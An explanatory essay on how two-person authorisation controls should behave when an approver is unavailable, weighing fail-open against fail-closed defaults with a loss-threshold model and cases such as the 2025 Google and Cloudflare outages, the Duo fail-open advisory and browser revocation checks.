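# What two-person authorisation rules should do when an approver is unavailable

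## What a two-person rule protects against, and what an absent approver does to it

A two-person rule, also called dual authorisation, requires two authorised people to agree before an action can go ahead. Banks use it for safe-deposit boxes, armed forces for nuclear weapons, and companies for the cryptographic keys that protect money and data. An approver is a person whose agreement the rule requires, or a key or device through which that person agrees. The rule depends on both approvers responding. If one does not, the request still has to be handled somehow, and unless the designer has chosen how, the outcome depends on a software default or on whoever is on duty.

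Suppose a company keeps the recovery key to its encrypted backups in an electronic vault, which releases the key only when two custodians approve. At two in the morning, the main database fails. One custodian requests the key and enters her approval, but her colleague doesn't answer his phone. If the vault stays shut, the company is offline until he wakes. If the vault opens on her approval alone, a thief who had stolen her password could also get the key by waiting until her colleague was asleep. Whether the request comes from her or the thief, the vault's software receives the same information, one valid approval and no response from the second custodian.

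### What the rule stops, and what gets past it

The rule protects against the failings of any one person. For the vault, that means a custodian who wants to sell the backups, a thief with one custodian's password, or a tired custodian about to release the wrong key. The US Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020), the instruction behind the two-person practice for the service's nuclear weapons, aims to "minimize and detect" opportunities for a lone individual to perform an incorrect act or an unauthorised procedure. The 2013 instruction it replaced aimed to make sure that a lone individual "cannot" do such a thing, according to The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. The newer wording is easier to defend, since the 2020 instruction lets one team member go briefly out of sight where constant observation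 is unsafe or physically impossible.

The second person has to check the action as well as sign for it. The *two-person control* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, requires each person to be capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorised procedures in the task. The Air Force instruction also requires both people to know the task's safety requirements and to step in at once to stop a wrong act. It forbids two people who hold only interim certification from forming a team. An approver who taps "approve" without reading the request meets the software's requirement but neither of these standards. He offers no protection against the thief with the stolen password, because he will approve the thief's request as readily as his colleague's.

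The rule also doesn't prevent collusion, because two custodians who agree to sell the backups satisfy it. Organisations have to deal with that danger by other means, mostly by choosing the people carefully. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter on the American stockpile, describes the screening for nuclear duties: a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of the personnel file and an interview, with periodic re-evaluation. Screening makes each person less likely to go bad, but two people who do can still defeat the rule. *The myth of the big red button*, Wiese's Air Force article on the missile force, concedes that those who pass remain open to the same temptations as everyone else.

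These military definitions describe two people who are physically present with the weapon for the whole task, so an absence is hard to miss. The Air Force instruction provides for absence by requiring the team to keep the rule in force until authorised personnel relieve them or they have secured the weapon. But when a vault collects approvals over a network, nobody learns that the second custodian is out of reach until somebody needs his approval.

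### Fail closed, fail open, and the other meanings of both

A control fails closed if it blocks the action when it cannot obtain a required approval, as when a vault that needs two approvals stays shut at two in the morning because one approver is unavailable. It fails open if it allows the action, as when the vault opens on one approval. Some designs lie in between. Under a timed release, a request with too few approvals takes effect after a set delay unless someone objects. Under an emergency override, often called break-glass access, one person acts without the second approval, with immediate notice to others and a later review.

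Both definitions describe only what happens to the action and do not address whether the outcome is good. This matters most when the action is protective. If two people must agree before a machine shuts down, a control that fails closed blocks the shutdown and leaves the machine running.

Writers on computer security often treat failing open as a fault by definition. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, lists "failing open" as another name for not failing securely, and attributes it to designers who want a product to "fail functional" to save on administration and support. Its example is a network switch, which normally sends each message only to the machine it is meant for. If an attacker floods the switch with false addresses and its address table overflows, the switch may start broadcasting every message to every machine, including an eavesdropper's.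 The opposite behaviour is often called "fail secure". A US defence requirement of 2015, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2015), uses that term for a boundary device, such as a firewall, that denies all traffic once it has failed. For a two-person rule, failing open is sometimes a mistake and sometimes a deliberate choice, depending on how much harm a wrongful block would cause.

Engineers in other trades do not always use "open" and "closed" the way security engineers do. A valve that fails open lets fluid through, which matches security usage, but an open electrical circuit carries no current, which reverses it. Usage varies even within electrical engineering. The Defense Department chapter describes a stronglink, a warhead component that is a kind of electrical combination lock, as one that "opens the energy circuit" when it receives the right signal, meaning that it lets the energy pass. Zelinskie's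 *Understanding "Failed Open" and "Fail Closed" in Software Engineering* defines failing open as defaulting to "an operational or open state", although in the shutdown example the machine stays operational because the control failed closed.

"Fail-safe" is a worse term because it doesn't specify who is to be safe. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the idea with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders from coming in but lets insiders out in an emergency. A locksmith told only to make the door "fail-safe" would have to ask which group the customer meant. A specification for a two-person rule is clearer if it names the action and states whether it goes ahead when an approver is unavailable.

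### Refusal, temporary absence and permanent loss

A request can be left with one approval for three different reasons. The second approver may have refused, may be temporarily unreachable, or may be permanently unable to approve because he has died or lost the only key he could approve with.

A refusal is the rule doing its work. The approver looked at the request, judged it wrong and stopped it. Any fallback meant for silence should therefore stay off when the answer is no; otherwise a requester who dislikes the answer can wait for the fallback and get her way. Some systems do let others overrule a refusal, but as a decision in its own right. In the Minuteman missile force, Wiese reports, several launch control centres can override a single centre that tries to inhibit an authorised launch. (A launch control centre is an underground post from which a two-person crew monitors the missiles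 and can launch or inhibit them.)

Temporary absence ends by itself when the colleague wakes up, the plane lands or the phone network recovers. The only loss comes from the delay. It may be a few hours offline, or a total loss if the action had to happen within the hour.

Waiting achieves nothing when the loss is permanent. *Paralysis Proofs*, a 2019 paper by Zhang, Daian and colleagues on the custody of digital assets, describes the extreme case, in which a cryptographic key is divided into shares among several holders and every share is necessary. Losing one share then freezes the asset permanently. No administrator can lift the block, because it comes from the mathematics and not from a policy that someone could change.

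All three can look the same on the requester's screen, because an approver who disagrees may not reply, and one who has died will not. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is easy to prove someone is available by having her sign a fresh message, but hard to prove she is unavailable, because the others may be lying about it. If the rule relaxes when a holder disappears, the remaining holders gain by faking the disappearance of a colleague who is alive and willing to object, or by cutting off her network access. Unavailability that an adversary causes in order to change what the control does is called an induced outage, and it also appears in the approval log as silence.

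A designer can easily remove part of the ambiguity by adding a "refuse" button and recording its use. A refusal is then no longer mistaken for an absence, unless the approver refuses without pressing the button. Telling a temporary absence from a permanent one takes longer, because the main evidence that an absence is permanent is the time that has passed without an answer.

### Always and never

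The vault can fail in two ways. It can block a legitimate action, as when the honest custodian cannot restore the database, or permit an unauthorised one, as when the thief takes the key. Specialists in nuclear command call the requirement to avoid both failures the always/never rule. In the Defense Department's formulation, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its intended target when the President has authorised it, and must never detonate in any other circumstances. Zhang and colleagues extend the rule to nearly all key management and access control, where a system should always be available to someone with valid authorisation and never to anyone without it.

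The Air Force has a term for each half. Captain Mark Wullschleger, a missile crew instructor whom Wiese quotes, calls the "always" half positive control, the ability to launch when the President orders it, whatever stands in the way. He calls the "never" half nuclear surety, the ability to prevent a launch that the President has not ordered. The meaning of "surety" varies between documents. The Defense Department chapter uses it for safety, security and positive control together, so that it covers both halves, and adds in a footnote that the nuclear community has no universally accepted definition.

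Peter Feaver, a scholar of civil-military relations, told the US Senate that this dilemma lies at the heart of nuclear command and control, that the field has no simple solutions, and that any proposed change to the system may have unintended effects (Feaver, 2017). His warning fits the history in *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, in which many measures that served the "always" side put the "never" side at risk, and vice versa. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes an extreme case, a "dead hand" system that would ensure a launch even if the country's political leaders were dead. The same article presents the two-person rule as a common way to manage the dilemma. That is true of command systems as a whole, but the rule alone serves only the "never" side, because it makes authorised actions harder as well as unauthorised ones.

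If the vault fails closed while the approving colleague is asleep, a thief can't exploit his absence, but every honest request also fails. If it fails open, honest requests succeed and so do the thief's. No default can both stop the thief and let honest requests through, because the software has the same facts in both cases. Improving one outcome without worsening the other requires more evidence about who is asking and why, or another person who can answer.

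Both errors happen in practice. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that over 980,000 bitcoin had been stolen from exchanges and about 4,000,000 had been permanently lost because their owners lost the keys. At 2019 prices, these were worth about $6.4 billion and $26 billion respectively. The comparison is rough because it excludes thefts from anyone but exchanges, and not all the lost coins were under joint control. Still, it gives designers reason to consider lost keys as well as theft.

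### Two principles from 1975

The usual response to an absent approver is to block the action. The best-known justification for this comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Its eight design principles are still taught in computer security, and two of them apply directly to the vault.

Separation of privilege, which the paper credits to Roger Needham, holds that a mechanism needing two keys is more robust and flexible than one needing a single key. Once the mechanism is locked, different people or organisations can hold the two keys in separate places. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to compromise what the lock protects. The paper's examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a weapon that fires only if two different people both give the correct command.

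A two-person rule prevents any single failure from opening a vault, but it also lets a single failure keep the vault shut, because both custodians' passwords are needed. Suppose, for illustration, that each custodian is unreachable 5% of the time and has a 1% chance of losing control of a password to a thief, all independently. A vault with one custodian is then unusable 5% of the time and has a 1% chance of being exposed to theft. A vault that needs two custodians is unusable whenever either is missing, which is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75% of the time, but a thief must get both passwords, which has a probability of 0.01², or 0.01%. The second custodian therefore cuts the risk of theft a hundredfold and roughly doubles the downtime. That is a very good trade-off for most secrets, provided that the two passwords really are independent. If both are stored on the same laptop, one theft exposes them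 both, and the company has the extra downtime with hardly any of the extra protection.

The principle of fail-safe defaults, which the paper traces to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965, determines what happens in that extra downtime. The designer should base access on permission rather than exclusion, so that access is denied by default and the mechanism identifies the conditions that allow it. A two-person rule built on this principle fails closed, so the action stays blocked while an approval is missing.

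Saltzer and Schroeder's reason is that people notice some mistakes sooner than others. A faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to fail by refusing it, which somebody soon notices, while a faulty mechanism that lists whom to exclude tends to fail by letting people in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. In the vault example, a custodian who cannot get her key will call the help desk within minutes, but a thief who gets it at two in the morning will not report the error.

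The argument for denying access by default concerns design errors and cases that nobody considered, and it applies to an absent approver only by extension. Quick discovery is valuable because somebody can then repair the fault. When an approver is asleep, everyone knows within minutes that the vault is shut, but that doesn't make him available. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" also lists "unauthorized denial of use" as one of three categories of security violation, along with unauthorised release and unauthorised modification of information. An intruder who silences an approver to keep the vault shut has therefore already committed a violation. None of the paper's eight design principles concerns keeping a system available to those entitled to use it, and it presents all eight as warnings rather than absolute rules.

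The strength of the case for blocking therefore depends on whether the approver's absence is temporary or permanent. If it is temporary and the action can wait, blocking delays the action by some hours and the 1975 reasoning applies almost unchanged. If the approver is gone for good, the only remedy is one the designer built in beforehand, because adding one later may require the same missing approval.

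## Deciding for each action whether silence should block it

The company that keeps its recovery key in a two-person vault probably applies the same rule to other actions. Suppose two custodians must also agree before the system disables an employee's account. At two in the morning, one custodian notices a thief using a colleague's account to copy customer records. She asks the system to disable the account, but the second custodian is asleep. If the control fails closed, the thief keeps copying until morning. If it fails open, the system locks the thief out within seconds, and a false request would at worst lock out an honest employee until somebody restores the account.

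The people and software are the same as in the recovery key case, and the approver is again not responding, but the sensible default is the opposite. A single system-wide setting for absent approvers will therefore be wrong for one of the two actions, so the designer has to choose a default for each.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the standard American catalogue of security controls, sets conditions on releasing information but addresses delay in revoking access. Under control AC-3(9), information may leave a system only if the receiving system provides specified protections and a check confirms that the information is suitable for release. NIST explains that organisations can directly protect information only while it is inside the system. Under AC-3(8), if a revocation has to be immediate and the system cannot make it so, the organisation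 has to find another way to do it. Neither control mentions an absent approver.

### What to ask about each action

Whether silence should block an action depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action if it turns out to have been wrong. Nobody can recall a released secret, whether it is a recovery key or the weights of an AI model (the numbers that training produces). If a recovery key leaks, the company can encrypt its future backups under a new one, but a thief with the old key can still read every backup he has already copied. An administrator can restore a disabled account in minutes. An action's name is a poor guide to whether it can be undone. Deleting a backup and disabling an account both take something away, but a deletion may be as permanent as a leak. NIST's catalogue has separate dual-authorisation controls for deleting or destroying backups and for wiping storage media.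 Designers can also make some actions reversible. If "delete" hides the files for thirty days before erasing them, a wrongful deletion does little damage for a month, and the company can use a looser default.

The designer also needs to know how fast harm grows while the request waits, and how long the approver is likely to be away. If the company loses $10,000 for every hour its database is down, and the second custodian will wake in five hours, blocking the recovery key costs $50,000. Other harms happen all at once, such as when a payment misses a legal deadline. Waiting can also make a wrongful release less damaging. *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of tactical information, which may be highly sensitive today and comparatively irrelevant tomorrow. Holding such information overnight removes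 much of the danger of releasing it, but the requester may no longer need it by then.

The decision also depends on the state that blocking leaves behind. Keeping the vault shut protects secrecy, because the backups stay encrypted and nobody new can read them, but blocking a revocation leaves the thief logged in. A designer can sometimes change what happens when nobody acts. Under AC-2(2), another control in the catalogue, the system removes or disables temporary and emergency accounts after a set period, without waiting for an administrator. Access then ends unless somebody acts to continue it, so an approver's absence cannot prolong it.

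For many actions these answers all favour the same choice. Releasing the recovery key can't be undone, the harm of waiting grows slowly, and the vault is safe while shut, so the control should fail closed. But the answers can conflict. Suppose two operators must agree before a chemical plant vents a tank that may burst. Venting is irreversible, which favours waiting, but the danger grows by the minute and neither option is safe. The designer then has to compare the size and likelihood of the two possible losses.

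### A threshold for allowing the action

Let B be the loss from blocking a legitimate request, and U the loss from allowing an illegitimate one. Let a be the probability that a request made during an outage is illegitimate. For simplicity, we assume that a correct decision causes no loss.

If the control allows the request, there is a probability a that it has let in an illegitimate one, so the expected loss is a × U. If the control blocks the request, there is a probability 1 − a that it has stopped a legitimate one, so the expected loss is (1 − a) × B. Allowing is the better choice when

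a × U < (1 − a) × B

Adding a × B to both sides gives a × (B + U) < B, and so the control should allow the action only if

a < B / (B + U)

Blocking an honest custodian from using the recovery key costs the company $50,000. If a thief with the key could do $50 million of damage, the threshold is 50,000 / 50,050,000, or 1 in 1,001. The vault should open on one approval only if fewer than about one in a thousand requests made during outages are illegitimate.

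The values are roughly reversed when a custodian wants to disable a stolen account. Blocking a genuine request leaves the thief free to do $50 million of damage, while allowing a false one costs $50,000 in lost work. The system should therefore disable the account on one person's word unless the probability that the request is false exceeds 50,000,000 / 50,050,000, or about 0.999. If 99% of such requests were false, allowing one would cost an expected $49,500, and blocking it an expected $500,000.

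The threshold depends only on the ratio of U to B, so a designer who cannot put a dollar figure on either loss can still use the rule by judging how many times larger one is than the other. The table uses invented losses to illustrate the thresholds for four actions that the company might put under a two-person rule.

| Action | B: loss from blocking a legitimate request | U: loss from allowing an illegitimate one | Allow on one approval if a is below |
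|---|---|---|---|
| Delete old backups | $1,000 | $50 million | 1 in 50,001 |
| Release the recovery key | $50,000 | $50 million | 1 in 1,001 |
| Install an urgent software fix | $500,000 | $5 million | 1 in 11 |
| Disable a stolen account | $50 million | $50,000 | 0.999 |

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem in which the unavailable approver is a machine. In *Risk-Based Access Control Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Molloy, Dickens and colleagues consider requests that arrive when the channel to the computer that rules on access is limited, costly or broken. They address cases in which the benefit of deciding outweighs the need to be certain the decision is correct. They mention an earlier proposal to keep local copies of past decisions. That makes sense for a machine applying a fixed policy, but it suits a two-person rule badly, because a colleague who approved last week's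 request has not looked at tonight's.

The formula needs accurate estimates of the losses, and U is easy to underestimate. Disabling an ordinary employee's account loses a morning's work, but disabling the second custodian's account removes an approver, so an intruder who could do that alone could cause the outage he wanted. U is therefore much higher than $50,000 for approvers' accounts, and the company might reasonably require two people to disable those accounts but only one to disable the rest. The formula also treats a loss of $50 million as a thousand times as bad as a loss of $50,000. If the larger loss would bankrupt the company, it should be given more weight than that, which lowers the threshold for releasing the key.

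### When nobody knows how many requests are illegitimate

The designer will usually have only a vague idea of *a*, the proportion of requests made while an approver is away that are illegitimate. The ordinary rate of illegitimate requests underestimates it, because honest custodians tend to save routine requests until their colleague is back and a thief has good reason to ask while he is away. An adversary who can cause outages raises *a* further.

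Records don't help much either. Suppose the company sees one request a year during an outage, and after ten years all ten have proved legitimate. That is weak evidence, because even if a quarter of such requests were illegitimate, a run of ten legitimate ones would happen about 6% of the time. To be 95% confident that a is below 1 in 1,001, the company would need about 3,000 outage requests in a row without an illegitimate one, which would take about 3,000 years. A new kind of attacker would also make the old record irrelevant.

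The designer can often decide without knowing a precisely. For the stolen account, any value of a up to 0.999 gives the same answer. The decision about the recovery key is more sensitive to a. Somebody might plausibly argue that 9,999 outage requests in 10,000 are honest, which would put a well below the threshold and favour opening the vault.

The designer has to allow for being wrong about a. Both expected losses are linear in a, so the designer should compare the threshold with the average of a's possible values, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose the designer is 90% sure that a is 1 in 10,000, but sees a 10% chance that someone is targeting the company, which would make a 1 in 20. The average is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 1 in 200. That is five times the threshold, so the vault should stay shut, even though the designer's best guess for a was a tenth of the threshold. When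 U is far larger than B, a small chance of a serious attacker can be enough to justify blocking the action.

The ranking of actions is more reliable than any single threshold because it depends only on B and U. If a is the same for every action, it determines only where in the table the designer draws the line between actions that fail closed and actions that fail open. With an average of 1 in 200, the line falls between releasing the key and installing the software fix, and it would stay there for any a between about 0.1% and 9%. The order can also hold even if the loss estimates are wrong. If the designer had overstated the larger loss tenfold and understated the smaller one tenfold in both cases, the thresholds would move to 1 in 11 for releasing the key and 10 in 11 for disabling the account, which would still be the better candidate for failing open.

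A large difference in a between actions can change the ranking. Thieves want keys more than they want accounts disabled, which only widens the gap between those two actions. But an intruder also has a strong motive to install his own code under the name of an urgent fix. If a third of the "urgent fixes" requested during outages were his, that share would be well over the action's threshold of 1 in 11, and the action should fail closed. A designer with time to investigate a for only one action should pick one like this, where a plausible change in the estimate changes the default.

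### What NIST requires, and what it stopped exempting

NIST's dual-authorisation control, AC-3(2), lets each organisation choose which privileged commands or other actions need two people. In Revision 4 of its control catalogue, from 2013, NIST did not include AC-3(2) in the baseline for any class of system, even those where a breach would do the most damage. An organisation that followed only the baselines would therefore have had no two-person rule under this control.

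In its Revision 4 guidance on the control, NIST wrote that organisations "do not require dual authorization mechanisms" when protecting the public or the environment calls for an immediate response. In Revision 5, from 2020, NIST replaced this exemption with advice to "consider the risk associated with implementing dual authorization mechanisms" in the same circumstances.

The older wording let one person take any action that counted as an immediate safety response, whether or not a second approver was available. An engineer designing the emergency stop for a water-treatment plant could cite it and leave out the second approver. This avoided putting people at risk while the control waited for an answer, but it did not account for U. Stopping a water-treatment plant for no reason can also endanger the public, and a stop button that needs only one person would let a lone saboteur do so.

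Under the newer wording, the engineer can still leave out the second approver, but she has to justify the choice. She can also keep the rule and either let it fail open when the second operator doesn't answer or add an emergency override. NIST gives no method for considering the risk, so she has to supply one. The B/(B+U) threshold is a reasonable candidate, where B is the harm from a late stop and U is the harm from a malicious one. She must also decide who may declare that an immediate response is necessary, because a thief can claim an emergency too.

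Both versions of the guidance cover only public and environmental safety, so a company whose database is down gets no exemption under the first and no specific advice from the second. Neither version specifies what the control should do when an approver doesn't answer. The change is an improvement for a careful designer, who now has to consider both losses, but a careless one can write "risk considered" in the file without doing so.

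### What blocking cost on 12 June 2025

B can be very large, though designers who think mostly about thieves may doubt it. Google's cloud outage of June 2025 is an example, although the missing approval there would have come from an automated check rather than a second person.

A Google program called Service Control checks that each request sent to Google's cloud services through their interfaces, or APIs, is authorised and complies with policies such as quotas, which limit a customer's usage. According to Google's full incident report, reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), Google had added a new quota check to the program on 29 May without proper error handling. On 12 June, a policy change containing blank fields was inserted. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region when it tried to read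 the blank fields. Google (2025) stated in its preliminary report that the faulty update caused the system to reject external API requests. Requests that nobody had judged to be bad failed because the program that should have approved them was down.

The preliminary report says the outage lasted three hours, from 10:49 to 13:49 Pacific time, with most regions recovering within two. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* cites a later end, 6:18 p.m., from Google's final report. Some products took longer to recover than the underlying system, which would account for the gap. The affected services included Gmail, Google Drive and Google Cloud's own key management. Ventrata, the customer that reprinted the report, had trouble with web checkout and payments, and GitLab's *Incident Review* records a backlog of automated jobs on its software-development platform. One faulty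 check had held up legitimate work across the world, but Google put no money figure on the disruption, so the outage cannot supply a value for B.

Google's engineers ended the blockage by bypassing the quota check. They had identified the cause within ten minutes, but it took about forty to finish switching the check off, and up to two hours and forty minutes for the worst-hit region to recover. Google promised to restructure Service Control so that it fails open when one of its checks breaks down. This is easy to defend for a quota check, because wrongly allowing a request lets some customer exceed its allotment for a few hours, which does much less harm than rejecting everyone. The case for failing open is much weaker when the check determines whether the requester has any right to the data, and Google did not distinguish between the two kinds of check in its published promise.

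Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, had an outage on the same day and did treat failed checks differently for different services. It lost a data store that many of its services depended on, partly because an outside cloud provider had failed. Hartman and Desai (2025), in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*, report that Access, the service through which customers' employees log in to company applications, is built to fail closed when it cannot retrieve a user's identity or the relevant policy. Every login that depended on identity failed during the outage, which lasted 2 hours and 28 minutes. For Turnstile, which tests whether a website's visitor is human, Cloudflare's staff used kill switches to turn off a verification step so that visitors could get through. This meant that a valid token, the digital proof of having passed the test, could be used more than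 once, which the step would normally have prevented.

Applying the threshold would produce the same difference. Cloudflare accepted the risk of a visitor reusing a token but not the risk of a stranger getting into a company's internal applications, which could do far more harm. However, its defaults did not cover everything, and some administrators' sessions that were already open failed to save their command logs during the outage. A designer going through a system action by action should therefore also decide whether people who are already logged in may keep running commands when the system cannot record them.

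## Outages caused by an adversary

Suppose again that the second custodian of the company's vault is unreachable 5% of the time. Honest requests will then go unanswered about 5% of the time, but a thief's requests may go unanswered more often, because a thief can wait for an absence or cause one.

The difference can reverse a decision. Say that one in every 10,000 requests for the recovery key comes from a thief. Honest requests arrive whether or not the second custodian is available, so 5% of them fall during outages, while a thief makes his only during one. Out of a million requests, all 100 from thieves arrive during outages, along with 49,995 of the 999,900 honest ones. About 1 in 500 requests made during outages is illegitimate, twenty times the overall rate. Under the B/(B + U) rule, the company should open the vault on one approval only if that proportion is below 1 in 1,001. The vault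 should therefore stay shut, but a designer who used the overall rate would open it.

A patient thief can wait for an outage instead of causing one. If the custodian is unreachable on 5% of nights, independently, the chance of at least one such night in thirty is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. The thief needs to know which night it is, since an attempt on any other night would alert the custodian. He might learn this from an automatic out-of-office reply, and a corrupt colleague in the same office would know anyway.

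### When an attacker holds one approver

Let c be the probability that an attacker compromises a given approver, by stealing their password or bribing them, and assume the two compromises are independent. Let s be the probability that an attacker who has compromised one approver can keep the other unavailable long enough to get a request through.

If the rule fails closed, the attacker needs both approvers, so the probability of an unauthorised action is c². If it fails open, he also succeeds when he holds exactly one approver and can silence the other. The probability of holding exactly one is 2c(1 − c), since it could be either of the two. The total is

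c² + 2c(1 − c)s

With c = 0.01, the risk is 0.0001 if the rule fails closed. If the rule fails open and s = 0.5, the risk is 0.0001 + 0.0198 × 0.5, or 0.01, which is a hundred times as high. At s = 1 it reaches 0.0199, which is worse than the 0.01 risk with a single custodian, because either person can now act alone and the company has two people who might go wrong instead of one.

| Control | Risk if c = 0.01 | Risk if c = 0.001 |
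|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Two custodians, fail closed | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Two custodians, fail open, s = 0.05 | 0.00109 | 0.000101 |
| Two custodians, fail open, s = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Two custodians, fail open, s = 1 | 0.0199 | 0.001999 |

At s = 0.5, a two-person rule that fails open is exactly as safe as one person, for every c between 0 and 1. Setting the fail-open risk equal to c and subtracting c² from both sides gives 2c(1 − c)s = c(1 − c), so s = 1/2. The two-person rule is safer only if an attacker who holds one approver will fail to silence the other more than half the time. At c = 0.01, a designer who used the 5% natural outage rate for s would expect a risk of 0.00109. If attackers could always silence the second approver, the risk would be about eighteen times that.

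Better password security also achieves less when the rule fails open. Cutting c from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the fail-closed risk a hundredfold, but at s = 0.5 or s = 1 it reduces the fail-open risk only about tenfold, because one compromise is enough.

Choosing s is hard because attackers differ so much. An outsider with a stolen password may not know who the second approver is, but a corrupt systems administrator may run the server that sends the approval requests, in which case s is close to 1. The designer should estimate s for the most capable attacker the rule has to stop. The fail-closed figure still depends on the two passwords being independent.

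### Silencing a person by telephone

Criminals have sold a way to make an approver unreachable by phone. Krebs on Security's *Busy Signal Service Targets Cyberheist Victims* describes an underground service that offered to tie up any mobile or landline in the world. Its sellers marketed it to thieves who rob the business customers of banks that call to verify large transfers.

The FBI's Newark office warned of such attacks in 2010, in a notice published by IC3, the US centre for internet crime complaints. Fraudsters took over bank accounts and asked the banks to change the customers' email addresses, phone numbers and account numbers. Meanwhile, automated diallers placed thousands of short calls to each victim, either silent or playing a recorded message, so the bank could not reach them to check the request. According to SC Magazine's *SMBs individuals being targeted by telephone DoS*, the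 FBI first learned of the technique from a Florida dentist who had lost about $400,000 from his retirement account.

A bank's call-back shows that an attacker can silence a person without touching his phone or the bank's equipment, though a call-back is not quite a two-person rule, since the same customer is supposed to make the request and confirm it. If an approver's only channel is a widely known phone number, s may be high even for an outsider.

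Blocking the transfer did not always end the attack. The FBI told SC Magazine that criminals sometimes contacted the bank again, posing as the customer, to ask for the transaction to go ahead. Others added their own phone number to the victim's account and waited for the bank to call it. A two-person rule has the same weakness if one person can change where approval requests go. Changing an approver's phone number should therefore require at least as much checking as the actions that person approves.

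### A login system cut off from its second factor

The best-documented case of an adversary causing an outage to get past a control involved a device rather than a person. *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Gain Network Access by Exploiting Default Multifactor Authentication* (2022), advisory AA22-074A from the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes an attack on a non-governmental organisation. The organisation used a product called Duo to add a second factor to its logins, so users had to confirm through a registered device as well as enter a password.

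As early as May 2021, the intruders guessed the password of a dormant account, and Duo's default settings let them register a new device for it. They exploited a known flaw in Windows to gain administrator rights, and used those rights to stop the login system from reaching Duo's server. By default, Duo's Windows software failed open when it could not reach the server, so a password alone was enough to log in to active accounts on the network. The intruders logged in as ordinary users, collected more passwords, and eventually reached the organisation's cloud storage and email.

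The missing approval was from a second factor rather than a second person, so nobody would have checked whether the login request made sense even if the server had been reachable. The intruders also had administrator rights before they cut the connection. The case therefore shows that s can be close to 1 for an attacker who controls the machine that asks for approval, but it doesn't show what a thief with one stolen password could do.

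Failing closed might not have stopped these intruders either. Broadcom's *EDR*, a support article on a security product that uses Duo and fails closed, explains that someone with local access to the server can turn off the second factor during an outage. An intruder with administrator rights might do the same. But failing closed would have locked out honest users, and their complaints might have exposed the broken connection.

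The FBI and CISA recommended that organisations review their configuration to protect against "fail open" and re-enrolment scenarios, then require the second factor for every user. They also told organisations to disable inactive accounts in every system, patch known flaws, lock accounts after repeated failed logins, and set alerts for changes to security-enabled accounts. They noted that any multi-factor authentication product can fail open, but they did not tell everyone to fail closed. Some customers would have objected if they had. Dburke225, a user on Duo's forum, wanted staff to be able to keep working when Duo was down, and thought it sounded bad to depend on the service around the clock.

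At least some of Duo's products let customers choose what happens when the service is unreachable. Duo's *Failing Open* explains that "safe" mode lets people in on the first factor alone, while "secure" mode rejects every attempt. An administrator might pick "safe" because it sounds cautious, without realising that it fails open.

### Browser checks that treated silence as approval

Web browsers faced the same choice for years, on a far larger scale. When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate from a company called a certificate authority, which vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to that site. If somebody steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate. Browsers checked for this by querying the authority's server through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). When no answer came, they chose to fail open by accepting the certificate, which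 browser engineers call "soft-fail", rather than fail closed by rejecting it, which they call "hard-fail".

Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, explained the objection in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker first has to intercept the victim's traffic, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. He can then usually block the browser's revocation query to the certificate authority too. Langley compared the check to a seat belt that snaps when you crash. In the model, s is close to 1 for almost every attacker who could use the certificate, however reliable the authority's servers are. Google Trust Services (2026), Google's own certificate authority, recorded an OCSP disruption of 82 minutes on 15 April 2026. Even with an outage of that length every month, the service would be up more than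 99.8% of the time, but an attacker running the hotspot could still block queries whenever he wanted.

Langley argued in ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) that hard-failing, the obvious remedy, would break ordinary browsing. Hotel Wi-Fi often makes guests log in through a secure page while blocking everything else, including the authority's servers, so a browser that refused to connect without an answer could not show the login page. Random network faults would cause more errors. Worse, an attacker could take down a large number of websites by overwhelming one authority's servers.

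GRC's *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* disagreed, and reported running Firefox with hard-fail switched on without a single problem. This is evidence that the random errors were tolerable for at least one careful user. It doesn't address the concern about overwhelmed servers, because attackers have little reason to target those servers until most browsers hard-fail.

Langley himself thought soft-fail worth having for signed programs. An attacker who emails somebody a malicious program usually doesn't control that person's network, so he would also have to intercept traffic to suppress the check. The protocol and the default are the same as for websites, but s is much lower.

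Browser makers have largely avoided the dilemma by fetching revocation data in advance. Chrome receives a list of revoked certificates through its update system and, according to Chromium's *CRLSets*, does not generally make live checks. An attacker can block the updates, but as ImperialViolet pointed out, he has to keep blocking them from the moment of revocation, whereas he would have to block a live check only during the attack. However, Mozilla's *CRLite* estimates that Chrome's lists cover only about 1% of revocations, or 35,000 out of four million.

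That figure comes from a competitor, Mozilla, which makes Firefox and has built a more complete system. Desktop versions of Firefox from 137 onwards keep a compressed record of every revoked certificate in the public certificate logs. The browser updates the record every twelve hours, which uses about 300 kilobytes of data a day. Mozilla planned to stop using OCSP for the most basic type of certificate in version 142. Its *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that the new system reached Android in version 145.

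Browsers that still make live checks have kept soft-fail. According to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025), most browsers proceed with the connection when the server is unreachable. An organisation can enforce hard-fail for certificates signed by its own authority, using a setting described in Microsoft's *Specify if online OCSP/CRL checks are required for local trust anchors*. Hard-fail is sensible here because the organisation can maintain the server that answers the checks and will itself bear the consequences if that server goes down.

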